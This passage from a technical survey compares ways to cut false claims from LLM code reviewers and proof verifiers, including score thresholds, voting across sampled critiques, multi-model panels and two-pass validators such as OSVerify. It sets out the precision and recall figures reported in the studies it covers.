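In every case, the filter reduced both recall and the share of bad comments. With the enclosing function, it lost nearly a third of the key bugs, and most of the remaining comments were still irrelevant or wrong.

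The last column may overstate the improvement. In one configuration with a smaller model, the full system found none of the key bugs, yet its share of bad comments was only 46.7%. The measure therefore seems to count a change that receives no comments as having no bad ones. If so, part of the gain came from the filter removing every comment from some reviews, not from better comments in the rest. Lu and colleagues chose the cut-off of 4 by judgment, with feedback from developers, and give no results for other values, so the data show two operating points for each setting but not the curve between them.

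*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that scores the risk of whole code changes, not individual claims, and approves some changes automatically. Meta relaxed the threshold from the 25th to the 50th percentile of risk, and the approval rate reached 60%. The comparison is between different periods, so other factors may have contributed.

### Instructions as a softer threshold

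Developers can also make a critic stricter by changing its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues traced a curve of precision against recall for OpenAI's code reviewer by varying its written guidelines, with each version producing one operating point. The strictest version asked for only "the most critical and certain breaking issues".

An instruction is harder to tune than a numeric cut-off. "Certain" may mean something different to each model, and an instruction that mentions both certainty and severity changes two things at once. An instruction also takes effect before the critic writes its claims, so there is no record of the ones it withholds. A developer who asks for every finding and filters by score afterwards can try another cut-off without rerunning the critic, and can check how many of the deleted claims were real, as *We Fixed the Scorer First* recommends. To meet an error limit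 with instructions, the developer has to run each version on the same labelled answers and keep the one that produces the most claims within the limit.

The documentation for Anthropic's *Code Review* suggests several such rules. A team can tell the reviewer to report problems in a certain folder only "if near-certain and severe", or to post at most five nitpicks. It can also require the reviewer to cite a file and line for any claim about how the code behaves. The citation rule could make reports more accurate as well as fewer, because looking for the line may reveal that the claim is false.

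### Moving the curve

Changing a threshold or an instruction only moves the critic along its precision-recall curve. For a fixed set of claims, improving the curve itself requires a score that ranks the claims better. In the OpenAI work, GPT-5.1-Codex had higher precision and recall than GPT-5, but it also had access to the whole repository and special supporting software.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) compares two systems on the same 200 warnings about operating-system code, 40 of them real bugs and 160 false alarms. BugLens, which leaves the final decision to a language model, removed 127 false alarms but also 14 real bugs. EVIDENT has a model build a small test setup for each warning and does not base the final decision on the model's opinion. With GPT-5.5, it removed 102 false alarms and no real bugs, leaving 58 false alarms. A developer could reach the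 same number of false alarms by using BugLens on a random 80% or so of the warnings and keeping all the others, but that would leave only about 29 of the 40 bugs.

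## Voting across several sampled critiques

Voting selects claims by how many critiques they appear in. A developer samples *n* critiques of one answer, groups the claims that describe the same flaw, and keeps every group with claims from at least *k* critiques. With *k* = 1, known as any-vote, the reader sees every claim. A majority rule keeps only the groups with claims from more than half of the critiques. Unlike best-of-*n*, either rule can combine claims from different critiques.

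Bugbot, a code reviewer made by the software company Cursor, launched with a voting rule. In *Building a better Bugbot*, Kaplan explains that the system reviewed each code change eight times, reordering the parts of the change each time to nudge the model toward different lines of reasoning. It then grouped similar bugs and dropped any that only one pass had found. Kaplan calls this majority voting, though a bug needed to appear in only two of the eight passes to be kept. He ranks the method among the most effective early improvements but gives no figures for it alone. Cursor later replaced the fixed passes with an agent that decides where to look, which brought larger gains.

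### Deciding when two claims are the same

Votes on whole answers are easy to count because each is a yes or a no. Claims are free text, and two critiques rarely describe a flaw in the same words, so the developer needs a rule for deciding when two claims describe the same flaw.

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) matches a reviewer's findings to known errors by whether their line numbers are within five of each other, how many words their descriptions share, and whether they name the same type of error. The same score could be used to compare claims from two critiques. A language model can also do the matching. The model Zeng and colleagues used agreed with human judgment about 90% of the time, although matching two loosely worded claims may be harder than matching one claim to a clear answer key.

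Any rule for matching claims across critiques can merge two different flaws or count one flaw as two. The `startswith` test in the `/safedir` program has two holes, one involving symbolic links and the other involving directories with similar names. If two critiques each report a different hole, their claims share a line, an error type and most of their vocabulary. A loose rule merges them, and the programmer may then fix only one hole. A strict rule counts a single database vulnerability as two flaws when one critique attaches it to the line that builds the query and another attaches it to the next line, which runs the query. Each claim then gets one vote, and a rule that requires two votes deletes both.

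### An example with eight critiques

Suppose a critic writes eight independent critiques of a program. The program has a flaw that is hard to find, and each critique names it with probability 0.3. Each critique also makes a particular false claim with probability 0.05, and a second, more tempting false claim with probability 0.6.

If each of *n* critiques independently makes a claim with probability *p*, any-vote keeps the claim with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A two-vote rule also drops claims that only one critique makes. With eight critiques and *p* = 0.3 for the hard flaw, it keeps that flaw with probability 1 − 0.7⁸ − 8 × 0.3 × 0.7⁷, or 74%.

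| Votes required | Hard real flaw | One-off invention | Repeated invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 94% | 34% | over 99.9% |
| 2 of 8 | 74% | 6% | 99% |
| 3 of 8 | 45% | 0.6% | 95% |
| 5 of 8 | 6% | under 0.01% | 59% |

A majority rule almost always discards the hard flaw. If 80% of critiques name an easy flaw, the rule would keep it 94% of the time, but a reader is more likely to notice an easy flaw without help.

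The effect on the reader depends on how many claims of each kind the critic might make. Suppose the program has four hard flaws, and the critic might invent 20 different one-off flaws and one repeated flaw. The table shows the average result.

| | Real flaws found | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One critique, no voting | 1.2 | 1.6 | 43% |
| 1 of 8 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 33% |
| 2 of 8 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 58% |
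| 3 of 8 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 63% |
| 5 of 8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 28% |

Requiring three votes yields more real flaws and fewer false claims than the single critique. Voting improves the trade-off between recall and fabrication here because the vote counts add evidence. Changing *k*, the number of votes required, afterwards only moves the cut-off. No value of *k* can keep the hard flaws and remove the repeated fabricated flaw, because the fabricated flaw gets more votes than they do.

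Poor matching reduces the gain from voting. If the matching rule splits the hard flaw into two equally common versions, the chance that at least one of them gets two votes falls from 74% to 60%. If it merges two unrelated one-off fabrications, the chance that a false claim passes the vote rises from 11% to 18%.

### How often findings recur in practice

The example assumes that real flaws recur more often than most fabricated ones. Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*. Their reference was the 44 findings that a conventional code analyzer reported in ten small JavaScript applications. Their employer, Snyk, sells that analyzer. Five configurations of Claude models scanned every application five times with the same prompt.

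Counting each configuration separately, the models found 158 reference vulnerabilities at least once, and found 134 of these in all five runs. They also reported 161 vulnerabilities outside the reference set, 80 of them in only one run and 22 in all five. If a vote had accepted every finding reported in at least one run, 50% of the distinct findings would have matched the reference. Requiring all five runs to agree would have raised that to 86% and kept 85% of the matches.

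The calculation probably overstates the benefit of voting. A finding counted as a match if it named the right type of vulnerability, but an extra finding counted as recurring only if it had the same type, file and line. This stricter rule makes the extra findings look less stable across runs than they were. Some of the extra findings were also real vulnerabilities. Voting could not recover the other 62 of the 220 possible matches, because the configuration missed them in all five runs.

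A voting rule also suits some models better than others. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort produced 60 extra findings, 37 of which appeared only once. A rule that kept only findings appearing in at least two of five critiques would have removed those 37. The same rule would have removed none of the five extra findings that Claude Opus 4.6 produced at medium effort.

Voting helps only when the sampled critiques differ. When Dong ran a Claude model at temperature zero, its verdict varied between readings on only 3 of 110 defective programs, so voting across eight such readings is nearly the same as using one.

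### Any-vote and majority voting on proofs

Huang and colleagues compared majority voting with any-vote on whole proofs. Their any-vote method, which they call pessimistic verification, rejects a proof if any of several checks finds an error. They scored both rules by balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of sound proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. On 300 graded solutions to olympiad problems, adding checks steadily improved the score under any-vote but hardly changed it under majority voting.

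Majority voting fails here because it strengthens the checker's existing tendency on each proof. Suppose the checker finds the error in one flawed proof 70% of the time and the error in another 30% of the time. With nine independent checks, a majority rejects the first proof 90% of the time and the second only 10% of the time. Averaged over the two proofs, majority voting catches errors at the same rate as a single check.

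Huang and colleagues also developed a progressive version, which checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. Three rounds take at most seven checks. The results below are for GPT-5-mini on all 1,000 solutions in IMO-GradingBench. The 66% is calculated from the other two figures in its column.

| | Single check | Progressive, three rounds |
|---|---|---|
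| Sound proofs accepted | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Flawed proofs rejected | 66% | 81.6% |
| Balanced F1 | 0.768 | 0.833 |

Balanced F1, like ordinary F1, can rise even if the frontier doesn't move. A better test is how many flawed and sound proofs the extra checks rejected among those that a single check would pass. On net, they rejected about 46% of the flawed ones and 7% of the sound ones. Rejecting 7% of the passed proofs at random would have raised recall only from 66% to between 68% and 69%, so the extra checks did distinguish flawed proofs from sound ones. The true loss of sound proofs is also smaller than the table shows, because some proofs graded as sound were actually flawed.

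This is good evidence that the method improves the tradeoff between recall and fabricated flaws, but Huang and colleagues did not compare it with a single check tuned to be equally strict. The progressive version also reads the proof in smaller pieces, so not all of its gain comes from having more votes.

Any-vote with twelve full checks isolates the effect of voting. On the 300-solution subset, it raised balanced F1 from 0.78 to 0.87 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.52 to 0.77 for the smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B. The GPT-5-mini result also shows that the checks are far from independent. A single check rejected 7.7% of the sound proofs in the subset, so any-vote over twelve independent checks would reject 62% of them. But a balanced F1 of 0.87 requires accepting at least 77%. Repeated checks must therefore mostly reject the same sound proofs. This means any-vote rejects fewer sound proofs than it would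 if the checks were independent, but also that requiring more votes would not clear the proofs that are repeatedly rejected.

Twelve full checks cost about 7.1 cents per proof, compared with 1.4 cents for the progressive version and 0.6 cents for a single check. For GPT-5-mini, both forms of any-vote improved balanced F1 more per token than having the model reason longer in one check.

Huang and colleagues also tested the methods without relying on benchmark labels, which can distort results. Gemini 3 Pro wrote and revised solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using each method to check its work, and the researchers graded the final proofs by hand. The model scored 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 with twelve full checks and 22 with a four-round progressive version. Six problems are too few to establish the size of the difference, and on one of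 them the model scored lower with either method than without checking.

### Merging reviews with a language model

A developer can also have a language model merge all *n* critiques into one, a method Zeng and colleagues call Multi-Review. The merging model has no fixed *k*. It can take agreement between critiques into account, but it can also keep a claim that appears only once or drop a common one that looks wrong.

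The low overlap between repeated reviews motivated the method. Across five runs of one model on SWR-Bench, only 27 real flaws turned up in every run. The benchmark contains about 950 known flaws, so requiring all five runs to agree would have given a recall of about 3%. Across different models, every model found 36 of the flaws. These results differ greatly from those of the Snyk test, and the material probably explains much of the difference. Snyk's applications were small and contained familiar vulnerabilities, whereas SWR-Bench uses real pull requests, and many of its "flaws" are design choices on which reviewers might disagree.

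With ten reviews by Gemini-2.5-Flash, merged by the same model, recall rose from 13.91% to 30.44% and F1 from 15.25% to 21.91%. Precision follows from the other two figures:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 21.91 × 30.44 / (60.88 − 21.91) ≈ 17.1%.

A single review had a precision of 16.88%, so by this calculation recall more than doubled at almost the same precision. The reader also gets more than twice as many false claims, about 1.4 per pull request instead of 0.65, if we count every claim missing from the incomplete answer key as false.

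Critics usually lose precision when they make more claims, so this probably improves the tradeoff between recall and precision. A comparison with a single review prompted for twice as many claims is missing. It is also unclear how much agreement between reviews contributed, because the merging model may have filtered claims on their content alone.

Most of the gain came from the first five reviews, which gave an F1 of 20.48% when merged. The next five added only 1.4 points, while the cost rose in proportion to the number of reviews. Five merged reviews by Gemini-2.5-Flash cost $0.0037 per pull request and slightly outscored one review by the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro, which had an F1 of 19.38% and cost $0.0059. Merging five reviews by the larger model raised its F1 to 23.84%. The reviews can run in parallel, so the extra waiting time comes from the merging step, which took about 13 seconds for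 five reviews and 24 seconds for ten.

### When the voters share a mistake

Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, reports an extreme case of agents repeating an invented flaw. In a campaign to find vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, more than 80 AI agents endorsed a supposed "padding oracle" in the code that handles encrypted messages. A padding oracle lets an attacker send altered messages and learn from the program's reactions whether each one decrypts to correctly padded data, which gradually reveals the original message's contents. All ten agents assigned specifically to review the claim confirmed it.

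The reported flaw did not exist. The agents had assumed that correct padding meant the program had recovered the real key, which is true only for the original message. When an altered message has correct padding, the program extracts a wrong key and fails a later integrity check, so the attacker sees the same result as for incorrect padding. A fresh agent compiled OpenSSL and ran three test cases, and the two with wrong keys returned identical values. No voting threshold could have removed the claim, because its reviewers had voted for it ten to nil.

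In the Snyk test, one application builds a database query from a user's input, which normally allows an attack called SQL injection. But the function that receives the query only prints it and returns an empty list, so there is no database to attack. All 25 model runs reported the vulnerability anyway. In another application, all 25 runs reported an SQL injection that Snyk's own analyzer had missed and that Tal and colleagues consider likely to be real. Because both claims received 25 votes, telling them apart requires reading the code that handles the query.

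Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing LLM Response Trustworthiness Using Voting Ensembles*, give a theoretical explanation of the difference. They distinguish "bewildering" questions, on which wrong answers scatter, from "deceptive" ones, on which wrong answers converge on a single plausible answer. Raising the vote threshold filters out scattered answers but leaves more questions unanswered. With 50 copies of Llama 3 70B doing multiplication, it raised the share of given answers that were correct from 61% to 88%. But if the plausible wrong answer is more popular than the right one, a large enough group will almost certainly choose it. Flaws invented in only one critique resemble the scattered answers, while flaws invented repeatedly resemble the popular wrong answer. In one respect voting protects critiques less well, because answers to a question compete for votes,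 while a false claim about one line can reach the threshold without outvoting another claim.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) models how much a shared mistake can weaken a unanimous vote. Nine voters each err 20% of the time in ordinary cases, but in one case in ten, something misleads them all and each errs 90% of the time. Unanimous wrong votes almost always come from the misleading cases and have a probability of 0.1 × 0.9⁹, or 3.9%. Unanimous right votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.8⁹, or 12.1%. About 24% of unanimous verdicts are therefore wrong, whereas independent voters with a 20% error rate would almost never be unanimously wrong. If a developer can double-check only some verdicts, it is best to check the unanimous ones first in this setting. If the misled voters err 80% of the time instead, it is better to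 check the close votes first.

Agarwal concludes that unanimity should not raise confidence by itself. He also describes the reverse error, in which agents unanimously dismissed a real flaw in an image-color library because triggering it seemed to require a 174-megabyte file. Another agent found a 4.8-kilobyte file that triggered it, and the flaw received an official vulnerability number. Agarwal does not report how often unanimous agents were right. In the Snyk data, findings that appeared in all five runs were much more likely to match the reference than findings that appeared once. Agreement is useful evidence on average, but it misleads when most models make the same mistake.

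### One model or several

Sampling one model repeatedly cannot correct a belief that the model always holds, so a natural remedy is to let different models vote. How well this works depends on whether their errors differ. Statisticians summarize the overlap as an effective number of independent votes. If *m* voters' errors have an average correlation of *r*, the number is

*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*).

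Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes, and an unlimited number with the same correlation would be worth only 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. Independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models supplied only about two effective votes on three tasks of this kind.

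Those models chose from fixed labels. Two models writing open-ended critiques agree on a falsehood only if they invent the same flaw, which should happen less often by chance. The OpenSSL and SQL examples show that it can still happen when a false claim follows a familiar pattern, though the SQL example involved only Claude models.

Direct tests on code have been discouraging. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) combined the findings of two models by any-vote and reported that every pairing had a lower F1 than the best model alone, because the models largely found the same bugs and the second one added its own false claims. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026) tried votes, averages and trained combinations of several code reviewers. The combination that did best on calibration data only tied the strongest single reviewer, at 73.5% accuracy in comparing pairs of candidate code changes.

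In Dong's measurements, twenty readings pooled from three model families flagged 48.2% of defective functions and 36.0% of correct ones, compared with 30.0% and 16.0% for eight readings from GPT-5.6 Terra. A developer could reach the same false-alarm rate by keeping the eight readings and flagging a random 24% of the functions they did not flag, which would give a recall of about 47%. On these figures, adding the other models by any-vote was hardly better than flagging extra functions at random. Agreement between families might still have been a useful signal, but any-vote ignores it.

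Small case studies are more favorable to mixing models. In Agarwal's work on libfuse, a file-system library, a model from a second family found errors in 3 of 19 proposed fixes that the first family had approved, along with three bugs that the first had missed. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system that searched for a proof of an open problem and used verifiers from two families. In 3 of 12 cases, the Gemini verifier approved an attempt that the GPT verifier rejected, once calling the work "mathematically rigorous, complete". The paper credits the disagreement between models with preventing false announcements. But the GPT verifier rejected every attempt in all 12 cases, so it alone would have prevented the false announcements. The cases also do not show whether it would ever accept a sound proof.

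Choosing a more diverse panel of voters improves accuracy slightly. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models, whose votes overlapped, and replaced at most two members. The best replacements raised the panel's accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points and a measure of its diversity by 25% to 56%, even though the removed models ranked among the six most accurate and the added ones ranked between 15th and 32nd.

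## Checking each proposed flaw in a second pass

Voting measures how often a critic makes a claim, so it cannot remove a fabricated flaw that appears in nearly every critique. A second pass examines the claim itself. A proposer first lists anything that might be wrong with the answer. A validator then judges each flaw separately, typically as not real, minor or substantial. Keeping only the substantial flaws removes both fabrications and nitpicks.

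The two passes can have opposite instructions. The proposer can list doubtful claims freely because readers see only those the validator confirms.

### Why judging a named flaw can be easier than finding one

Nie and colleagues give an example from Hard2Verify, a set of 200 model-written solutions to competition problems. One problem concerns a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution assumed that every cut runs all the way across the large rectangle. Expert annotators had marked every step as correct.

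The assumption is false. One counterexample is a square whose top half is left whole and whose bottom half is cut into two smaller squares. The cut between the smaller squares stops halfway up, where it meets the top piece. Only two pieces have a corner at that point, so the division follows the rules, but the cut does not cross the square. A reader has to suspect one sentence in a long argument to find this error, but can check it in about a minute when given the counterexample.

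Nie and colleagues expect the same difference in difficulty for language models. They cite earlier research in which models often failed to locate errors in reasoning but could correct them once given the location. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) also say in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that reviewing reported issues is easier than finding them, and that models learn to review issues from fewer examples.

### The proposer limits recall

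A validator can delete claims but cannot add any. Let *F* be the set of real flaws, *G* the flaws the proposer lists and *K* the ones the validator keeps. Every member of *K* is also in *G*, so

recall = |*K* ∩ *F*| / |*F*| ≤ |*G* ∩ *F*| / |*F*|.

The right-hand side is the proposer's recall. If the validator keeps a share *s* of the real flaws the proposer listed, final recall is the proposer's recall multiplied by *s*.

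Precision depends on how much more often the validator keeps real flaws than false ones. If it keeps a share *s* of the real flaws and a share *f* of the false claims, the ratio of real to false claims is multiplied by *s*/*f*. Suppose a proposer lists 80 of 100 real flaws and 240 false claims, and the validator keeps 90% of the real flaws and 10% of the false claims. The reader then sees 72 real flaws and 24 false ones, so precision rises from 25% to 75% while recall falls from 80% to 72%.

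A proposer that lists more candidate flaws is not always better. If it listed 90 real flaws and 810 false claims, the same validator would keep 81 of each. The reader would see nine more real flaws and 57 more false claims.

The ceiling is strict only when errors are counted by claim, because when they are counted by answer, a validator gets credit for rejecting a flawed proof even if the flaw it confirmed was fabricated.

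### How OSVerify works

Nie and colleagues' OSVerify applies this design to mathematical proofs. A model splits the proof at a suitable point, then splits each half again, stopping if a part is too small to divide. Two rounds of splitting give up to seven overlapping texts: the whole proof, two halves and four quarters. The proposer examines each one with the full problem and proof in view. For every alleged error, it must quote the passage, explain what is wrong and trace how the error affects the conclusion. Its instructions favor reporting an apparent gap in a crucial step because the validator will check it.

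The validator receives the problem, the full proof and one proposed error. It first decides whether the error is real, which includes checking that any counterexample satisfies all the assumptions of the claim it is meant to disprove. If the error is real, the validator decides whether it is serious enough to reject the proof. Its prompt states the priority as "False FAIL is worse than missed FAIL."

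The standard for "serious" varies with the test. For Hard2Verify, omitting a nontrivial argument counts as serious. For FirstProof-Eval, a set of 94 solutions to research-level problems, the same omission can be minor if the proof gives a coherent route to the result, because experts accept sketches. The researchers gave the same standards to the methods they compared with OSVerify.

In the main tests, the validator judged each proposed error 16 times. If *p*(*e*) is the share of verdicts that call error *e* substantial, the proof's rejection score is

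*s* = max *p*(*e*), taken over all proposed errors,

or zero if the proposer found none. For example, a proof with three alleged errors that received 2, 5 and 15 "substantial" verdicts has a score of 15/16. OSVerify then rejects proofs whose score reaches a cut-off, chosen by the one-sided rule described earlier.

To test whether proposed errors are easier to judge than whole proofs, Nie and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b judge both on FirstProof-Eval, with 15 verdicts each. AUROC was 0.68 for whole proofs and 0.90 for proposed errors. However, humans labelled the proofs, whereas GPT-6 Astra labelled the proposed errors, and the 0.90 excludes any error the proposer missed. It shows that the validator separates real errors from false ones well, but not that the complete system ranks proofs that well.

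### Results at the same false-alarm limit

Comparing complete systems is the better test. The table shows the share of flawed solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones.

| | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, 16 votes on the whole proof | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with a trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |
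| GPT-5-mini, 16 votes on the whole proof | 58.1% | 82.9% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, OSVerify | 82.9% | 85.7% | 60.0% |

OSVerify outperformed voting in every comparison, although the gain for GPT-5-mini on Hard2Verify was small. On Putnam100 with gpt-oss-120b, the share of flawed solutions left for an expert to read fell from 61.6% with voting to 29.6% with OSVerify. Since both methods have the same false-alarm limit, this is evidence that OSVerify improves the tradeoff between recall and false alarms.

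The validator also makes it practical to reject a proof based on a single claim. When Nie and colleagues applied any-vote to 16 verdicts on whole proofs, both models exceeded even a 10% limit on Putnam100 and FirstProof-Eval. OSVerify can also reject a proof based on one claim, but only after checking that claim repeatedly.

More voting on whole proofs would not have closed the gap. Increasing the verdicts per proof from 16 to 64 lowered gpt-oss-120b's recall from 41.4% to 39.7% on Putnam100 and left it at 35.6% on FirstProof-Eval. Extra verdicts on individual claims helped more when the limit on false alarms was strict. With no false alarms allowed on FirstProof-Eval, increasing the verdicts per claim from 10 to 30 raised GPT-5-mini's recall from 13.6% to 52.3%.

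OSVerify also did better than voting on Putnam100 when each method used about 128,000 tokens per solution. With the 5% limit, voting caught 41.4% of flawed solutions, OSVerify 86.2%, and OSVerify with a trained validator 94.8%. On Hard2Verify, the proposer listed about 3.4 errors per solution, and checking them used roughly half of OSVerify's tokens.

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each cut-off on the same solutions they used for scoring. In the equal-cost comparison, they also used those solutions to choose OSVerify's best combination of splitting depth and number of verdicts, so they had more settings to pick from for OSVerify than for voting. The test sets are also small. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid solutions, so a 5% limit on false rejections allows only one.

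The gap is too large for these choices to explain fully. In the test described earlier, with cut-offs set on separate proofs, OSVerify still caught most flawed solutions at the 5% limit, while voting caught none. However, some of the gain may come from reading the proof in parts, not just from the validator.

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify with stronger commercial models on 11 mathematical preprints from OpenAI. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, though the main conclusions held after correction. In another paper, it found a mistake that human readers and 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed. The method can therefore find errors that other reviewers miss, but these cases are little evidence of its precision without a count of the false claims that also passed the validator.

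### Training the validator

A developer can train the validator on individual claims, because each claim either justifies rejecting the proof or does not. Nie and colleagues built a training set of 1,687 proposed errors. They labelled every error proposed for a valid proof as not substantial. For a flawed proof, a model with access to the reference answer judged each proposed error five times, and the researchers kept the error as a substantial example only if at least three verdicts agreed. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the validator for matching the labels.

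Training helped most when no false alarms were allowed. Under that limit, recall on Putnam100 rose from zero to 85.8%. It had been zero because the untrained validator gave at least one valid proof such a high score that any cut-off high enough to avoid flagging it caught no flaws. Recall on FirstProof-Eval rose from 50.4% to 57.8% under the same limit, although its problems were not in the training data.

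When the researchers trained without first checking the claims about flawed proofs, treating them all as substantial, recall at the 5% limit fell by 4.8 points on Putnam100 and 2.3 on FirstProof-Eval. The researchers never did a similar check on the labels for valid proofs. If a supposedly valid proof contains an error its graders missed, training teaches the validator to dismiss a correct claim. Such proofs are not rare, since the researchers had to relabel five of the 42 "valid" solutions in Hard2Verify as flawed.

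Training the validator did not help on Hard2Verify, where recall fell from 84.7% to 83.2%. Nie and colleagues explain that the untrained validator had already reached the highest recall the proposer allowed. Another experiment supports this: when they replaced the proposer with a method that checks a proof in self-contained blocks, recall at the 5% limit rose to 94.4%. A better validator could not have achieved this, because it can only check flaws that the proposer has already listed.

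### Checking the checker in DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeekMath-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a second pass mainly during training. Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier to describe the problems in a proof and give it a score of 0 for a fatal error, 0.5 for minor errors or 1 for a complete proof. If experts gave the proof a score *s* and the verifier gave *s′*, the verifier earned a reward of

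1 − |*s′* − *s*|.

This reward does not depend on the verifier's reasons for its score. A verifier that correctly gives a flawed proof a score of 0 earns the full reward even if the flaw it reports is invented. Counting errors by answer has the same weakness.

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had mathematicians rate the verifier's analyses on whether the reported issues existed and justified the score. They trained a "meta-verifier" to predict these ratings, then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The verifier could now receive no reward for a correct score supported by an invented flaw. Unlike OSVerify's validator, the meta-verifier rates an entire analysis, which may contain several claims.

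The average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores for proofs remained equally accurate. This suggests that it gave better reasons without becoming more lenient. But the meta-verifier supplied the quality ratings, and the verifier was trained to raise them. If the meta-verifier accepts some fabricated flaws as real, the verifier could learn to produce them, and its rating would still rise. Ratings from experts who had no part in the training would show how much fabrication fell.

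The meta-verifier also helps to label new proofs. The verifier analyses each proof several times, and the meta-verifier repeatedly checks each analysis that reports a problem. An analysis counts as valid if most of these checks confirm it. The proof receives the lowest score any analysis gave it, provided enough analyses with that score are valid. If no analysis reports a legitimate problem, the proof receives a 1. Unclear cases go to an expert or are dropped from the dataset. This procedure replaced human labelling in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with experts' judgments but give no figure.

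A low rate of fabricated flaws matters when the finished model searches for proofs. On the hardest problems, it revises a proof until 64 separate analyses find nothing wrong or it reaches 16 rounds. If each analysis of a sound proof had an independent 1% chance of inventing a flaw, the proof would fail at least one of the 64 about 47% of the time. With this search, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, above the best human score of 90. That score reflects the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

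### Anthropic's code review

Code review products use the same two-pass design. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published in March 2026, describes a service in which several agents look for bugs in parallel, then check them to filter out false alarms and rank the rest by severity. According to Anthropic's documentation, each agent looks for a different kind of problem, and the verification step compares each candidate with how the code behaves. The service labels findings "Important", "Nit" or, for bugs that predate the change, "Pre-existing". An average review takes 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25, depending partly on how many candidates need checking.

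The published results are Anthropic's own figures, not a controlled comparison. The company says that 16% of its pull requests received substantive review comments before it adopted the system and 54% did afterwards, which shows only that the system comments more often.

Anthropic also says that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This figure may understate the error rate, because people often ignore a bad comment without marking it. On OpenAIReview, for example, users voted against only about 1% of all comments, but 41% of the votes they cast were negative.

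*How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a process that had several more layers by October 2026, with verifiers voting on each finding before it reaches the author. Unresolved findings block the change, so a fabricated flaw that passes the vote can hold up sound code. Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, and the share that the team later had to reverse fell by more than 40%. This improvement cannot be credited to the verifiers, because there was no comparison group and the team also relies on automated tests, a separate security review, staged releases and human approval for risky changes.

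Checking can also run for too many rounds. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions one change that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and a reviewer that focused mostly on existing code. In each new round, the proposer can invent another flaw or criticize text introduced by a fix. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026) reports that the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to reconsider the change.

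The main objection from paddo, a software developer, is that every reviewer and voter in the process is a Claude model. Claude also writes and reviews about 90% of the code, according to Osmani (2026) in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*. The proposer and the validator could therefore both miss a mistake that Claude tends to make as the author.

In 51 reviews that paddo examined, Codex, Grok or Gemini checked changes that Claude had already reviewed. In 29 of them, the other model reported a serious bug that Claude confirmed when asked to check it. About one in four of the other models' findings were wrong, and Claude discarded them. The other models acted as proposers, and Claude acted as a validator from a different model family.

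The numbers are rough, as paddo acknowledges. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and some entered the code after Claude's review. Claude also decided which findings were correct. Paddo did not ask Claude to review the same changes again, so some of the new bugs may be ones any further review would have found. The logs come from paddo's own projects, so they do not measure how often Anthropic's process misses bugs.

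### Validators with instructions to refute

A validator that is asked whether a claim is correct may agree with it by default. *Refute-or-Promote* instead assigns some agents to disprove each claim. Agarwal used this procedure to look for defects in software libraries, compilers and technical standards.

Several agents first search different parts of the code for possible vulnerabilities. One agent then argues that a candidate is real, while two others try to refute it. The refuters see the claim but not the argument for it, so that a persuasive case does not sway them. The candidate passes if neither refuter finds a reason in the code to reject it and the argument for it is plausible. A second stage repeats this with two advocates and three refuters, who receive different amounts of background. Candidates that pass both stages then undergo a practical test and review by a critic from another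 model family.

This process eliminated about 135 of about 171 candidates, or 79%. The first stage removed 63% of all candidates, and the second removed 42% of those left. In the two campaigns that used its final version, the process eliminated 25 of 30 candidates.

A validator could eliminate 79% of claims at random, so a high elimination rate is not evidence of good judgment. Better evidence is what survived, including four flaws with official vulnerability numbers and several corrections that outside maintainers accepted. But one experienced operator chose the targets and could overrule the agents, and the procedure changed during the work. Agarwal did not measure recall or test what happens when one part is removed.

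Recall is a particular concern when a single refutation can eliminate a claim. If each refuter has an independent 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a real flaw, the flaw survives two refuters 81% of the time and five refuters 59% of the time. Adding refuters under this rule makes the filter stricter, so some of the gain in precision comes from trading away recall.

### Mistakes that a second pass leaves in place

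A validator removes careless inventions more easily than errors it would make itself. Suppose a proposer lists 50 real flaws, 80 careless inventions and 20 false claims based on a misconception the validator shares. On each pass, the validator keeps 90% of the real flaws, 10% of the careless inventions and 90% of the claims based on the shared misconception.

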